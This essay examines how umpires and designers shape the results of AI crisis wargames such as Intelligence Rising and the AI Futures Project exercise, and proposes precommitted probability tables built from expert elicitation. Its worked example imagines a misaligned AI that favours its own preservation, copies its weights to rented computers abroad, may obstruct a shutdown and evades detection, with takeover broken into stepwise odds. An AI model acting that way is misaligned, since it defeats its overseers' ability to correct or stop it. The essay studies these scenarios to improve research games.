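# Limiting umpire and designer influence over the outcomes of AI wargames

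## What does an umpire decide in an AI crisis game?

A wargame is an exercise in which people play actors in a conflict or crisis, and their decisions change what happens next. Wargames began in Prussia, where officers used them from the late 18th century to learn strategy. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) lists later uses in business, medicine, politics and education. Since about 2017, a small number of researchers have run wargames about advanced AI. Players act as presidents, company heads and sometimes the AI system itself, and play through a few imagined years in which AI becomes far more capable. Most of these games are tabletop exercises, in which people talk around a table or on a video call and finish within a few hours, led by one or more facilitators. A run is one playing of a game from start to finish.

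A player in an AI crisis game can attempt almost anything. She can announce that her company will cut the power to a data centre, or that her country will blockade Taiwan, and the umpire decides what happens as a result. (Other writers call the umpire an adjudicator, facilitator, moderator, game master, control or white cell.) Each such decision is a ruling, and making rulings is called adjudication. The designer is whoever wrote the scenario, roles, rules and starting assumptions before play began. One person can do both jobs, and in both games described below, people from the team that built the game have also umpired it.

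In AI research, a misaligned AI is a system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. It could do so without malice, for example by valuing its own continued operation slightly above its operators' instructions. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Misalignment does not guarantee loss of control, because a misaligned system may still be easy to switch off.

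Informed people disagree about how likely either one is. Steven Adler, who has played the AI in one of these games, writes that he and many other AI researchers believe nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want. In August 2025, TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* quoted Dean Ball, who had just left a post as a White House adviser, as saying that most people in the Trump administration thought an explosive cycle of AI improving itself was overblown and unlikely. An umpire can't stay out of that disagreement, because sooner or later a player does something whose result depends on who is right.

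### Free, rigid and mixed adjudication

Under rigid adjudication, written rules, tables and dice determine the results, as in a board game, and no umpire is needed. Under free adjudication, the umpire decides the results of the players' actions. Turnitsa (2016), in *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, writes that free adjudication can handle situations the rules did not foresee, but it takes a lot of time and work and leaves results open to the umpire's opinions and biases. A mixed method, which Turnitsa calls semi-rigid, gives the umpire a formal system to consult and lets the umpire depart from it when play goes beyond what it covers. Turnitsa takes an example of a calculation that a rulebook can handle from naval gunnery. If a gun fires 100 rounds and each has a 0.25 chance of hitting, the umpire credits 25 hits. That calculation can draw on long experience with naval guns, but nobody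 has a comparable table for what a government does in the week after an AI company reports a runaway system, so AI games use some mix of rigid and free adjudication.

### Intelligence Rising

The best-documented AI wargame is Intelligence Rising, which researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and elsewhere developed from a free-form role play. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) covers 43 runs between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours of play.

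There are four teams, two of them states and two of them technology companies. Intelligence Rising's *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides that briefs new players, names the USA, China, Alphabet and Tencent. A round lasts about half an hour of real time, and according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a page by the Cambridge centre where the game began, it stands for two years. In each round a team does two things:

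- It chooses two "policy actions", which can be anything the players think up. They might pass a law, hack a rival or start a negotiation.
- It assigns its AI researchers, which the game counts as units of "talent", to projects on a technology tree. The tree is a chart of which technologies must come before which others. A team that has reached the first level of language technology can, for instance, build automated propaganda and gain a point of soft power.

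Each team commits to its actions without knowing what the others have chosen, and the umpire then resolves all the actions together. Teams can keep some actions secret, and the umpire resolves those privately. The results depend on four numbers for each team (hard power, soft power, cyber power and budget) and also change those numbers.

The rules for research are close to rigid. In the version Avin and colleagues describe, each unit of talent provides one die. The rules for policy are much freer. According to the briefing slides, the umpire resolves actions by rolling several six-sided dice, and each 5 or 6 is a success. An action that needs only one success has a 33% chance with one die, 56% with two and 70% with three. The slides don't include a rule for how many dice an action earns or how many successes it needs, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that the facilitator still had to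 use a good deal of on-the-spot judgement for free-form actions.

The facilitator's most important judgement is how safe an advanced AI system turns out to be. A team wins by safely developing a "transformative" technology, but everyone loses if any team develops one without sufficient safety measures. The ruling on whether the measures were sufficient can therefore decide whether a run ends in victory or in catastrophe for all four teams. Different facilitators handled this ruling somewhat differently.

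### The AI Futures Project exercise

The other game comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group that also wrote AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research and superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. AI Futures Project's *About Us* page gives the exercise four hours and 8–14 players, and counts more than 30 runs. Play begins in April 2027 of the scenario. An American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human, and China has stolen its weights, the long list of numbers that make up a trained AI system. The group chose this moment because it is the last one in the scenario that feels to them anything like a robust prediction. Everything the umpire rules on therefore lies beyond the point where the designers trust their own forecast. (A later session moved the start to January 2028.)

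Rounds last about 30 minutes and cover one to three months. The event page for that later session, *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, lists roles for the US government, the leading company's management and its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs. The umpire, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world, rules on contested actions, and rolls dice when the outcome is uncertain. The umpire therefore has to judge whether an outcome is uncertain before rolling.

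In the run that Adler joined, AI abilities grew at the pace of the AI 2027 forecast. The designers set that pace, though players could respond to it. The AI's values came from a dice roll that Adler made at the start, which gave him a system that was not evil but would put its own preservation above the good of humanity if it had to choose. A different roll would have led to a different game, which fits the AI Futures Project's summary of its runs. Most end with the development of superintelligence, and the AI follows human intentions in some and is misaligned in others. Cyberattacks happen in every run, and a few runs escalate to a third world war.

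### One turn, step by step

The formats specify who resolves an action, but an example gives a better sense of how much there is to resolve. This one is an invented two-month turn in the style of the AI Futures exercise. In the previous turn, an engineer at the leading laboratory noticed that an unusual amount of data had left the company's network. The players now state their moves. The laboratory's chief executive orders a full shutdown of the model and tells staff to stop every running copy, cancel its passwords and lock the weights away on a disconnected disk. The American president tells cloud companies to search their machines for stray copies. China's player waits to see what happens. The AI's player has told the umpire in a private note that the AI has been copying itself to rented computers abroad.

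The players have finished. Before the next turn can start, the umpire has to answer at least these questions:

1. Did the copying work? The note states an attempt. The weights of a large model are a very big file, and the laboratory has some level of security, which the umpire may never have had to specify until now.
2. If it worked, how many copies got out, and where are they?
3. Can the copies run? They need specialised chips, and somebody has to pay for them.
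4. Did the model see the shutdown coming, for instance because it reads the company's messages?
5. Can it obstruct the shutdown from inside? The AI's player decides whether it wants to. The umpire decides whether it is able to.
6. How good was its plan? Adler points out that his own plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's would be. An umpire who takes a clumsy plan at face value has ruled that the AI is no cleverer than its player, and one who improves the plan has started playing the AI.
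7. Do the laboratory's staff carry out the order, and how fast?
8. Does an escaped copy keep the same goals as the original, and do the copies cooperate?
9. Do the cloud companies comply with the president, and does their search find anything? Could it turn up something harmless that looks like a copy?
10. What does the shutdown cost? Customers lose a service, and the laboratory loses its best researcher, which may put a rival ahead.
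11. Who finds out? China's player and the press will both act next turn on whatever the umpire tells them.
12. What does the laboratory itself believe? If a copy is running abroad and nobody has seen it, the umpire must describe a success to the chief executive and something else to the AI's player.
13. Is it over? If the surviving copies are beyond anyone's reach, this is loss of control, and there may be no next turn.

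Most of these depend on the first. If the umpire says the copying failed, the turn becomes an expensive false alarm and the chief executive seems to have overreacted. If it succeeded, the run may be close to its end. Small differences of opinion also compound from one step to the next. Suppose an escaped copy survives only if the copying worked, the copy can run and the search misses it. An umpire who gives each step a 50% chance has given the copy a 12.5% chance of surviving (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), while one who gives each step an 80% chance has given it 51%, though neither estimate would sound extreme for any single step.

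Experts could help with some of the thirteen questions. Someone who has worked at a cloud company could say something useful about question 9, and an accountant could make a start on question 10. But questions 5 and 8 depend on how a system that does not exist would behave. The umpire has a few minutes to answer all thirteen, because the players are waiting and the next round has to fit into the afternoon. In the online discussion of *thoughts on ai safety megagame design*, a participant in an AI Futures wargame wished for a simulation that responded accurately to players' creative strategies and complained that the game master only had time for quick improvised calls.

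### Games that teach and games that serve as evidence

The umpire supplies much of the story in an AI wargame, and whether that matters depends on the game's purpose. If the game exists to teach, or to make people take a danger seriously, the umpire may push the players towards the lesson as long as they know it is happening. A flight instructor does something similar by failing an engine in the simulator. The trainee knows the instructor caused the failure, and still learns what to do when an engine fails. But the airline could not cite that session as evidence that engines fail often, and the umpire's push is likewise a defect if somebody offers the game's result as evidence about the future.

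Ross Gruetzemacher, who moderated the Paris run that TIME described, steered it in this way fairly openly. When the American team blocked all chip exports to China, he told the players that this had raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. Later, when no team had spent anything on safety research, he told them that an AI catastrophe was now a matter of when, not if, and that the world might stand a chance if they found a way to work together. The teams kept racing, and one released a model it was not sure about. The model escaped human control and wiped out humanity with nanotechnology. Gruetzemacher told TIME he hoped players would leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". The game met that goal, but it would be weak evidence that neglecting safety research leads to extinction, because he had told the players halfway through that it would lead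 to catastrophe.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed Intelligence Rising both to explore the space of plausible AI futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic and existential risks from advanced AI. They class it as primarily a teaching game that is also useful for exploration. CSER lists the game's first function as making radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible" to policy teams and students. Yet the 2024 paper also draws conclusions from the runs for policymakers, including that good outcomes almost always require coordination between rivals. In March 2025, Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* dropped the distinction between teaching and exploration and treated the game as evidence, reporting that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition.

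The AI Futures Project's designers say their exercise has informed their thinking about how advanced AI might develop, and that experience from more than a dozen tabletop exercises helped shape AI 2027. Players now start from that scenario, and AI progresses at the pace it describes. If their games end much as the scenario does, the set-up is part of the reason.

Steering weakens some claims less than others. CSER also lists studying how policy teams and students think about conflict over AI as one of the game's functions. If an umpire warns a team that an export ban makes war likelier and the team imposes the ban anyway, an observer has learned something about those players, even though the umpire set the odds of war and they may not match the true odds.

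## Where do umpires' and designers' beliefs enter, and have they changed results?

Gruetzemacher's warnings to the Paris players were easy to notice because he made them aloud. Designers and umpires can also shape a run in many less visible ways, some of them before the players arrive. These are easiest to trace in Intelligence Rising, because its makers disclose more than most. The three people who facilitated its 43 runs had also helped create the game, and later co-wrote the paper about it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators who are also designers push narratives in particular directions, "both explicitly and implicitly". They add that the three facilitators are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and that existing facilitators recruit new ones through their professional networks.

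### Before the players arrive

The designers start by choosing how fast AI improves. In Intelligence Rising, they set a faster pace than their own median estimates so that players would leave thinking progress might come sooner than they had expected. A short timeline also kept the geopolitics familiar. To the designers' chagrin, the faster pace proved surprisingly accurate. That supports the game's realism, but a run in which transformative AI arrives within a decade is not evidence that it will, because the designers chose the pace.

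Designers can also report as a finding something they built into the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed the game so that companies race ahead and create problems for governments, unless governments act early. They then report that companies outpaced governments in most games, and they include this among the five insights that policymakers most need to hear. The finding partly reflects players' choices, since those in government roles could have acted early and mostly didn't. But the game made falling behind the default for governments, and a designer with more faith in regulators could have chosen another default and seen the same players do better.

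The choice of which actors to include is another assumption. In Intelligence Rising, large companies are teams, but outside startups appear only as sudden shocks. The designers consider this a weakness because startups have led much of the real progress. They are more comfortable leaving out actors who neither build advanced AI nor directly govern it. When they included such actors as teams in early free-form games, those teams had few actions available and rarely affected the outcome. But the umpire in a free-form game decides what a protest movement or a small country can achieve, so those results may reflect the umpires' beliefs about how much influence such actors have.

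Beliefs also enter through the odds that an advanced AI is misaligned. In the AI Futures exercise, a die roll at the start determines whether it is, so whoever assigns values to the faces of the die is stating a belief about alignment. In Intelligence Rising, each team that builds the most advanced kind of AI rolls separately for safety at the end, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending. If each system has a 75% chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 75% with one developer, 56% with two and 42% with three. Several teams often reach the technology together on the final turn, so this rule makes races look dangerous even if every team is fairly careful. A designer who expected a safe AI to be able to contain an unsafe one would have written a different rule.

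Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe runs in which the parties agree to slow down until safety is verifiable, and nobody cheats successfully. Even these cooperative runs typically require a die roll to settle the ending. This may well be the right way to represent an unsolved technical problem, but it also means that the players can't reach safety by their own decisions alone.

The actions available to players also reflect the designers' beliefs. Intelligence Rising's technology tree includes safety technologies, which implies that a team can achieve safety with enough talent and time. A designer who thought ordinary engineering would produce alignment without separate safety work would have left those technologies out, and one who thought nobody could solve alignment in time would have made them unreachable.

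### During play

Once play starts, the umpire's beliefs enter through rulings. For example, when the American team tries to nationalise a company (take it into government ownership), facilitators may demand extra checks to model opposition within Congress and a legal challenge by the company. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' example for China, the government nationalises Baidu without any such check and gains a decisive advantage in cyber power. They then list as a recurring trend that full nationalisation is acceptable in China but not in the West, and that this often helps China. Many experts on the two countries would agree with the extra checks, but the trend partly reflects how facilitators ruled, and facilitators didn't all resolve nationalisation in the same way.

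An umpire also influences a run by deciding when to ask a question. If the teams sign a treaty on AI, the facilitator may use an optional rule and secretly ask each party whether it will comply or try to defect. Usually at least one defects. The question is reasonable because real governments would certainly consider cheating, but some teams might never have thought of it if the facilitator hadn't offered it as an option. The paper's finding that defections are common therefore depends on that prompt to an unknown degree.

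Prompts don't always work, though. In almost all games the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay, and no team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns. Many of those players already worked on AI risk or were training to do so. This is one of the more interesting results from the game, because the umpire was holding the door open and nobody went through it. (The victory conditions reward teams that develop the technology, so the designers had some influence on this result as well.)

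Then the umpire has to tell the players what happened. Suppose a laboratory's monitoring software flags an odd transfer of data. One umpire might report "an unexplained transfer, probably a backup", and another "signs that the model may be copying itself". Neither has ruled that the AI escaped, but the player acting as the laboratory's chief executive is much more likely to order a shutdown after the second report. The wording matters less if the players can investigate, but the umpire also decides what their investigation finds.

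### In the written report

People who write up a run remember only some of what happened. Facilitators of Intelligence Rising completed a documentation form for 17 of the 43 games and also wrote a report for the client for about a quarter of the games. The form asked for a narrative of the run and a ranking of eleven themes, including agreements, military threats and espionage, so the designers had chosen in advance which themes facilitators should look for.

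Gruetzemacher and colleagues took precautions when preparing the paper. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated any of the games, led the exercise. He gave each of the three facilitators a reminder document drawn from that person's own forms, and each wrote a list of answers alone before they grouped the answers together. This made it less likely that one confident colleague would set the agenda, but the three were still not independent because, as they point out, they had been exchanging lessons for years.

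The three also report that facilitating the games made them significantly more worried about an AI race, and especially about a war over AI. Some of that may be sound learning, since players did things that the facilitators had not planned. But the facilitators had made the rulings that turned those moves into wars. An umpire who thinks that races lead to war could rule accordingly, become more convinced when the game ends in war, and bring that stronger belief to the next run.

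### How far a small difference can go

Reasonable umpires can produce very different endings, even when they differ only modestly on each ruling. Suppose that an AI takeover needs four rulings to go the AI's way: it must copy itself out, find computers to run on, avoid detection, and gain control of something important. The chances multiply, as in the earlier example of the escaped copy. An umpire who gives each step a 50% chance, assuming that the earlier steps succeeded, produces a takeover in 6% of games (0.5⁴ = 0.0625). One who gives each step 70% produces it in 24% (0.7⁴ = 0.2401). The second umpire is only 1.4 times as generous to the AI on each ruling, but takeover becomes almost four times as common.

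The result also depends on how the umpire divides up the story.

| What a takeover requires | Umpire who says 50% | Umpire who says 70% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two rulings, both for the AI | 25% | 49% |
| Four rulings, all for the AI | 6% | 24% |
| Six rulings, all for the AI | 2% | 12% |
| Any one success in four attempts | 94% | 99% |

An umpire who breaks the same plan into more steps should give each step higher odds of success. Otherwise, the extra detail alone makes takeover less likely. In the last row, the AI instead has four separate routes and needs only one to succeed. Both umpires then nearly always get a takeover, so their results hardly differ. Whether an umpire assumes that the AI needs every step to succeed or only one route can therefore matter more than the percentages, and she may make that choice without noticing.

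The players won't notice either, because someone who has watched five games without a takeover can't tell which umpire ran them. The chance of five such games in a row is 25% under the 70% umpire and 72% under the 50% umpire.

### Downes-Martin's argument

Stephen Downes-Martin, a professor at the US Naval War College, made a general case against trusting umpires in this position long before anyone ran a game about advanced AI. Downes-Martin (2011), in *Adjudication*, reasons roughly as follows:

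1. In ordinary attrition warfare, where each side tries to wear the other down, physics and long records of small battles establish what could happen. The umpire only has to pick one of the possible outcomes, either with dice or by choosing the one that best serves the game's purpose.
2. A novel problem has no such physics or records. His example is an information war during a regional nuclear conflict, of which there have been about zero.
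3. The umpire must therefore decide what could happen before deciding what did happen.
4. The umpire also decides what each team gets to know. To steer the players towards the problem that the sponsor cares about, the umpire has to forecast how they will react to it.
5. The umpire knows no more about the novel problem than the players do. Bringing in expert advisers only raises the question of why those experts aren't playing.
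6. So the umpire is inventing the rules during play "from a position of ignorance", and the players can respond only to the world that the umpire describes. That makes the umpire the dominant player.

The later version of the argument, in *Adjudication* (Downes-Martin, 2013), applies only to games that explore poorly understood situations, not to games that teach officers about well-understood ones. Downes-Martin blames the problem on two mistakes, treating umpires as impartial controllers and making the players' decisions the main output of the game.

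AI games fit the description well. Nobody has fought a war over superintelligence, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say their scenarios rely on the facilitators' background knowledge. But the argument's second and fifth steps are too broad if they're meant to cover every ruling, since experts could have helped with some of the thirteen questions in the shutdown example. The argument applies fully to questions about how the AI itself would behave, and the more an ending depends on those questions, the more the umpire controls it.

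Downes-Martin's use of psychology is weaker. He cites research in which people in the lowest quarter for competence rated themselves well above average, and he infers that umpires of novel problems are unskilled and don't know it. But the researchers measured competence relative to other people, which they could do because their tests had a scoring key. If nobody is skilled at a novel problem, the research doesn't show who will overrate themselves. He also lists three risk factors found in nearly all cases of scientific fraud: thinking one already knows the answer, career pressure, and working in a field where nobody expects to reproduce an experiment exactly. He is right that wargames often have all three, but so does a lot of honest research, and the list doesn't show how often the factors lead anyone astray.

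The best reply to the main argument is that umpires do control outcomes, but outcomes are not the point of a game. At a 2022 forum on adjudication, summarised by Burns, Berbrick and colleagues (2022) in *War Gaming Research Forum*, Pete Pellegrino argued that people should focus on what the players decide, not on what the umpire decides. *When the world's at stake*, published in War on the Rocks, similarly places much of a game's value in how and why players reach their decisions. On this view, a team's choice to impose an export ban despite the umpire's warning is worth watching even if the umpire made up the odds of war.

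Downes-Martin responds that people can't reliably predict what they would do with different information, so decisions made in a game are poor predictors of decisions in a real crisis. An umpire who controls the information influences decisions as well as outcomes. Some evidence from the Cold War suggests that this influence has limits.

Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, used declassified records of American wargames to study why officials refrained from using nuclear weapons. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, counts 26 games in Pauly's data, played between 1958 and 1972, and discusses one called DETEX. Its designers tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and low-risk as possible, but the players still didn't use them, because they couldn't see how nuclear bombing would deter further attack. Burns and colleagues add that in the games Pauly studied, the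 control team sometimes asked players outright whether they would use nuclear weapons, and the players remained reluctant. Senior officials were much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s.

DETEX shows that a designer can push hard for a result and fail to get it, but this may not apply to AI games. By the 1960s American officials had spent years thinking about nuclear weapons, and they came to the game with firm opinions. An official who has never thought about an AI copying itself has much less basis for resisting the umpire's views.

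The same doubt applies to Downes-Martin's proposed remedy. Besides studying umpires as players, he wants analysts to stop treating decisions as the product of a game and to study beliefs instead, including what message a team meant its action to send, what message the other side received, and what each expected to happen. A nuclear game at the Naval War College in 2009 collected data in this way. He expects the method to work because people tend to keep their beliefs even against contrary evidence, so the beliefs a player shows in a game should be the ones she would bring to a real crisis. Yet Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that players' beliefs about AI can change greatly during play, though this is only an impression that facilitators formed during and just after games. If it's correct, a player's beliefs at the end of an AI game may partly come from the umpire.

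### Cases in which an umpire changed the result

The best-known example is the Japanese navy's game of the Midway operation, which its officers played aboard the battleship Yamato in early May 1942, a month before the battle. The usual account comes from a 1950s book by two former naval officers, Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya. In the game, American land-based aircraft attacked the Japanese carriers. Okumiya, who was umpiring, threw dice that gave nine hits and sank two carriers, the Akagi and the Kaga. Matome Ugaki, the fleet's chief of staff, who was presiding, reduced the hits to three. Only the Kaga then counted as sunk, and it was back in service for a later stage of the game. In the real battle, the Americans sank all four carriers in the force, including the Akagi and the Kaga.

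Ugaki belonged to the staff whose plan the game was testing, so the story is often told as a warning about umpires who protect their own side's plan. Historians have reason to be cautious about the story. In their 2005 book *Shattered Sword*, Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully found Fuchida unreliable on important parts of the battle, although on this point Fuchida's co-author was describing his own dice rolls. Ugaki's ruling is also easier to defend than the story suggests. In the real battle, the land-based aircraft that attacked the carriers scored no hits, so even three was too high an estimate. Dive bombers from American carriers did the damage. If the account is accurate, Ugaki changed the result of the game, but he may not have changed the result of the battle, because the planners might have gone ahead even after losing two simulated carriers.

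Millennium Challenge 2002 was a three-week American exercise that cost about $250 million and combined computer simulation with live troops. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red, the opposing force. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger so the Americans couldn't intercept them. He then attacked with missiles and swarms of small boats, and sank more than a dozen ships, including an aircraft carrier. The controllers refloated the fleet and continued the exercise. They later restricted what Red could do, and Van Riper gave up his command in protest.

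The organisers of Millennium Challenge had a reasonable case for refloating the ships. Thousands of people were waiting to train, and ending the exercise in its opening days would have wasted their time. The restrictions on Red are harder to defend, because the exercise was also supposed to test new ways of fighting. US Joint Forces Command, which ran it, acknowledged in its report that Red's freedom had shrunk until the end state was scripted. By the usual definition, which *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) also uses, the last part of the exercise had largely stopped being a wargame. An American victory in it couldn't show that the new methods worked.

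We know about both cases because everyone present could see a person change a result that dice or a simulation had already produced: the sinking of the Akagi in one game and of the American fleet in the other. An umpire who rules freely on whether an AI escaped has no earlier result to overturn. If she wants the AI to fail, she can rule that it failed, and no one will see anything to object to. The shortage of similar scandals from AI games is therefore weak evidence that their umpires have been neutral.

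One of Pauly's games went wrong less dramatically but may resemble AI games more closely. According to Burns and colleagues' summary of a talk he gave in 2022, it was one of the few games in which players used nuclear weapons. The team playing the Soviet Union had submitted a contingency order for a pre-emptive strike. The strike went ahead without the control team giving the players a chance to decide whether to issue the order. The players said afterwards that they had been unable to think of anything else, and that they might not have used the weapons if they had had more time to discuss it. An audience member suggested that the control team should have asked whether the players still wanted the order carried out, because drafting a contingent order is much easier than giving one.

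The account is short and second-hand, and we can't know what the Soviet team would have answered. But this can happen without anyone wanting a nuclear war, because an umpire with a pile of orders and little time can treat a conditional order as if its condition had been met. The same mistake can easily happen in AI games, where players can file secret orders and a lot happens in each round. If an American team writes "strike the Chinese data centres if they are about to overtake us", the umpire decides whether China is about to overtake and whether to check with the team.

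### Has anyone compared umpires directly?

A proper test of umpires' influence would give several umpires the same scenario and player moves, then compare their rulings. No one appears to have published such an experiment for AI wargames, and research on military games offers little help. Wilden, Nasim and colleagues, in *On Benchmarking and Validation in Wargames*, searched for work published from 2012 to early 2022 on how to judge and benchmark wargame adjudication. They found 53 documents, kept 14 as relevant, and concluded that the field has no universal method of analysis. None of the 53 titles mentions a comparison of umpires. They searched only one database, so a comparison could exist elsewhere, for instance in an unpublished military report.

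Intelligence Rising comes closest to supplying the data. Its three facilitators ran 20, 19 and 15 games (some of them together), so someone could count how often each facilitator's games ended in catastrophe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't break down the endings by facilitator. The count would be hard to interpret anyway, because the facilitators had different players and kept learning from each other.

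Comparing the endings of whole runs would also take a lot of time. The two umpires in the calculation above have takeover rates of 6% and 24%. An experimenter would need about 63 runs under each umpire to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. At Intelligence Rising's average run length, comparing just these two umpires would take nearly 600 hours of play.

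## What does it achieve to fix the probabilities before play?

A precommitted probability table makes an umpire's interference as easy to see as Ugaki's was in the Midway wargame. The organisers list possible events and fix their chances before play, and the umpire rolls dice to decide which ones happen. If the table gives an escaped copy of an AI a 30% chance of staying hidden and the roll means it is found, an umpire who wants the copy to survive has to break a written rule.

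The AI Futures exercise and Intelligence Rising fix a few probabilities before play and leave many others to the umpire. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of AI wargames with and without a full table of probabilities. The case for using a full table rests on arithmetic, military practice and research on expert judgement.

### Building the table

The organisers start by listing events, and the thirteen questions from the shutdown example would make a reasonable first draft. For each event, they record when the entry applies and what counts as success. "The AI escapes" is too vague, because one panellist may picture a stolen file that nobody can run and another a working system with money and a plan. A more usable entry would be: "At the end of this two-month turn, at least one working copy is running outside the company's control, and no company or government has identified it."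 The entry includes the length of the turn because hiding for a week is easier than hiding for a year.

Success and failure also come in degrees. *Dice, Risk & Adjudication*, a set of slides by Mouat from the British military's wargaming school, divides success into "normal", "culminating" and "unfortunate", and failure into "common failure", "defeat" and "disaster". An unfortunate success for the hidden copy might be that nobody finds it, but a search shuts down most of the computers it was renting. If the table doesn't define these degrees, the umpire will define them after seeing the roll. An article from CSIAC, an American defence information centre, describes a hybrid in which a model produces a range of likely results and either chance or a referee picks one. If the referee picks, her preferences again influence the outcome.

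Each entry then needs a base chance, given as a number because, as Mouat points out, English has no adjective that most people take to mean a 30% chance. It also needs modifiers for circumstances. In Mouat's example, a marksman hits on a roll of 8 or less on a ten-sided die. Short range, a good scope and an unaware target each add 1 to that number, while cover, movement and tiredness each subtract 1. An AI table could work the same way, with a penalty for the hidden copy if cloud companies are searching for it.

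Adding fixed modifiers to a probability works badly near 0% and 100%. The marksman with all three advantages needs 11 or less on a ten-sided die, so he can't miss. A bonus of ten percentage points triples a 5% chance but raises a 60% chance by only a sixth. The organisers can avoid these problems by making each modifier double or halve the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Halving the odds turns a 30% chance into 18%, doubling them turns it into 46%, and no number of modifiers can bring it to 0% or 100%.

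When the table is complete, the organisers either publish it or seal it. Halsey Alfa, a programme at the US Naval War College in which student officers repeatedly play out a Pacific war, gives every team equal access to its tables, according to Burns and colleagues. That makes sense for officers who would know roughly how well their own missiles work. But a president in an AI crisis would not know the 30% chance assigned to a hidden copy, and a player who knows it may plan around it. To seal the table, organisers can leave a dated copy with an outsider. They can also publish the file's hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters a single digit. After the run they release the table, and anyone can check that it has not changed.

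The umpire should roll the dice in the open, but much of an AI game is secret. If she rolls for a hidden copy of the AI in front of the laboratory's chief executive, he learns that something is hidden. She can avoid this by making the same roll every turn, whether or not a copy exists, or by rolling in front of an observer who isn't playing.

### Asking a panel for the numbers

There are no records from which to estimate the chances of most events in an AI game. Researchers in fields such as conservation have had the same problem for decades and have developed formal ways of asking experts for estimates.

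One is the IDEA protocol (for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Hemming, in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, describes the steps:

1. The organisers recruit a diverse group of experts.
2. Each expert investigates the question alone and gives a private estimate.
3. The organisers combine the estimates and send everyone feedback.
4. The experts discuss the question with a facilitator.
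5. Each gives a second, anonymous estimate, and the organisers combine those.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) gives the purposes of the discussion as clearing up ambiguous language, sharing evidence and encouraging critical thinking. Clearing up language matters for a table of AI events because a panellist who says 10% and one who says 70% may have understood "identified" differently. The discussion isn't meant to produce agreement, and because the second estimate is anonymous, a junior researcher can keep disagreeing with a famous one.

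For each question, an expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and her confidence that the truth lies between those two values. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, researchers tested the method by randomly assigning 76 people to eight groups and asking them about 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. They scored the answers after the events had happened, and they present the protocol as a way of improving such judgements. That is encouraging, but the reef outcomes were known soon enough to score the answers, whereas a panel on escaped AI systems may never learn how accurate its judgements were.

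Roger Cooke's "classical model" tries to deal with this by having each expert answer calibration questions as well as the real ones. The calibration questions come from the same field, and the organisers know the answers (Colson and Cooke, 2018, *Expert elicitation*). An expert's judgements get more weight if, on the calibration questions, the true values fall inside her ranges about as often as she said they would, and if her ranges are narrow enough to be informative. In 33 applications between 2006 and March 2015, fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate, which is a strong reason not to let one knowledgeable person fill in a table alone.

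It is less clear whether the weighting itself helps. Colson and Cooke, in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weights beat equal weights in all but one of the 33 studies. But they used the same calibration questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which favours the method, and they acknowledge that a true test on fresh questions is rarely possible. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that combining the experts' full ranges improved predictions by 58% with performance weights and 29% with equal weights, compared with a plain average of the experts' middle estimates. So half of the gain came from asking for ranges and combining them properly, which needs no calibration questions. Cooke developed the method and co-wrote all three papers. Other researchers report that equal weights often do well enough when only a single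 best guess is needed.

For the hidden copy, a calibration question might be how long human intruders stayed inside a particular company's network before anyone noticed. An expert who does well on such questions knows something about detection, but she may not know anything about detecting an AI, and nobody has the answers needed to score her on that.

This takes a lot of work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used IDEA to estimate how AI changes the risk of cybercrime. Its model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses alone had ten uncertain factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert faced 50 estimates, each with a range and reasons. The researchers cut the number by skipping factors that already had at least an 85% chance. An AI wargame also needs probabilities for treaties, blockades and elections. Its organisers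 probably have time for this much care only on the handful of entries that the ending depends on.

### The hidden copy, worked through

Suppose five panellists finish their second round with estimates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 70% for the chance that the copy stays hidden for the turn. The organisers need one number to roll against, and they could reasonably derive it from these estimates in several ways.

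The median, or middle estimate, is 30%, and the mean is 36%. A third option is the geometric mean of odds, which converts each chance to odds (1/9, 1/4, 3/7, 1 and 7/3), multiplies them, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a chance. The product here is 1/36 and its fifth root is 0.488, which converts to a chance of 0.488/1.488, or about 33%.

The difference between 30% and 36% compounds over several turns. A copy that has to stay hidden for four turns in a row succeeds 0.8% of the time at 30% per turn and 1.7% at 36%. An organiser who has seen the estimates and wants more escapes can pick the mean and give a good reason for it. The organisers therefore have to fix the combining rule before the estimates arrive.

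The rules also react differently to changes in the panel.

| Panel's estimates | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 20, 30, 50, 70% | 30% | 36% | 33% |
| The most worried panellist says 99% instead of 70% | 30% | 42% | 51% |
| A second panellist who says 70% replaces the one who said 10% | 50% | 48% | 47% |

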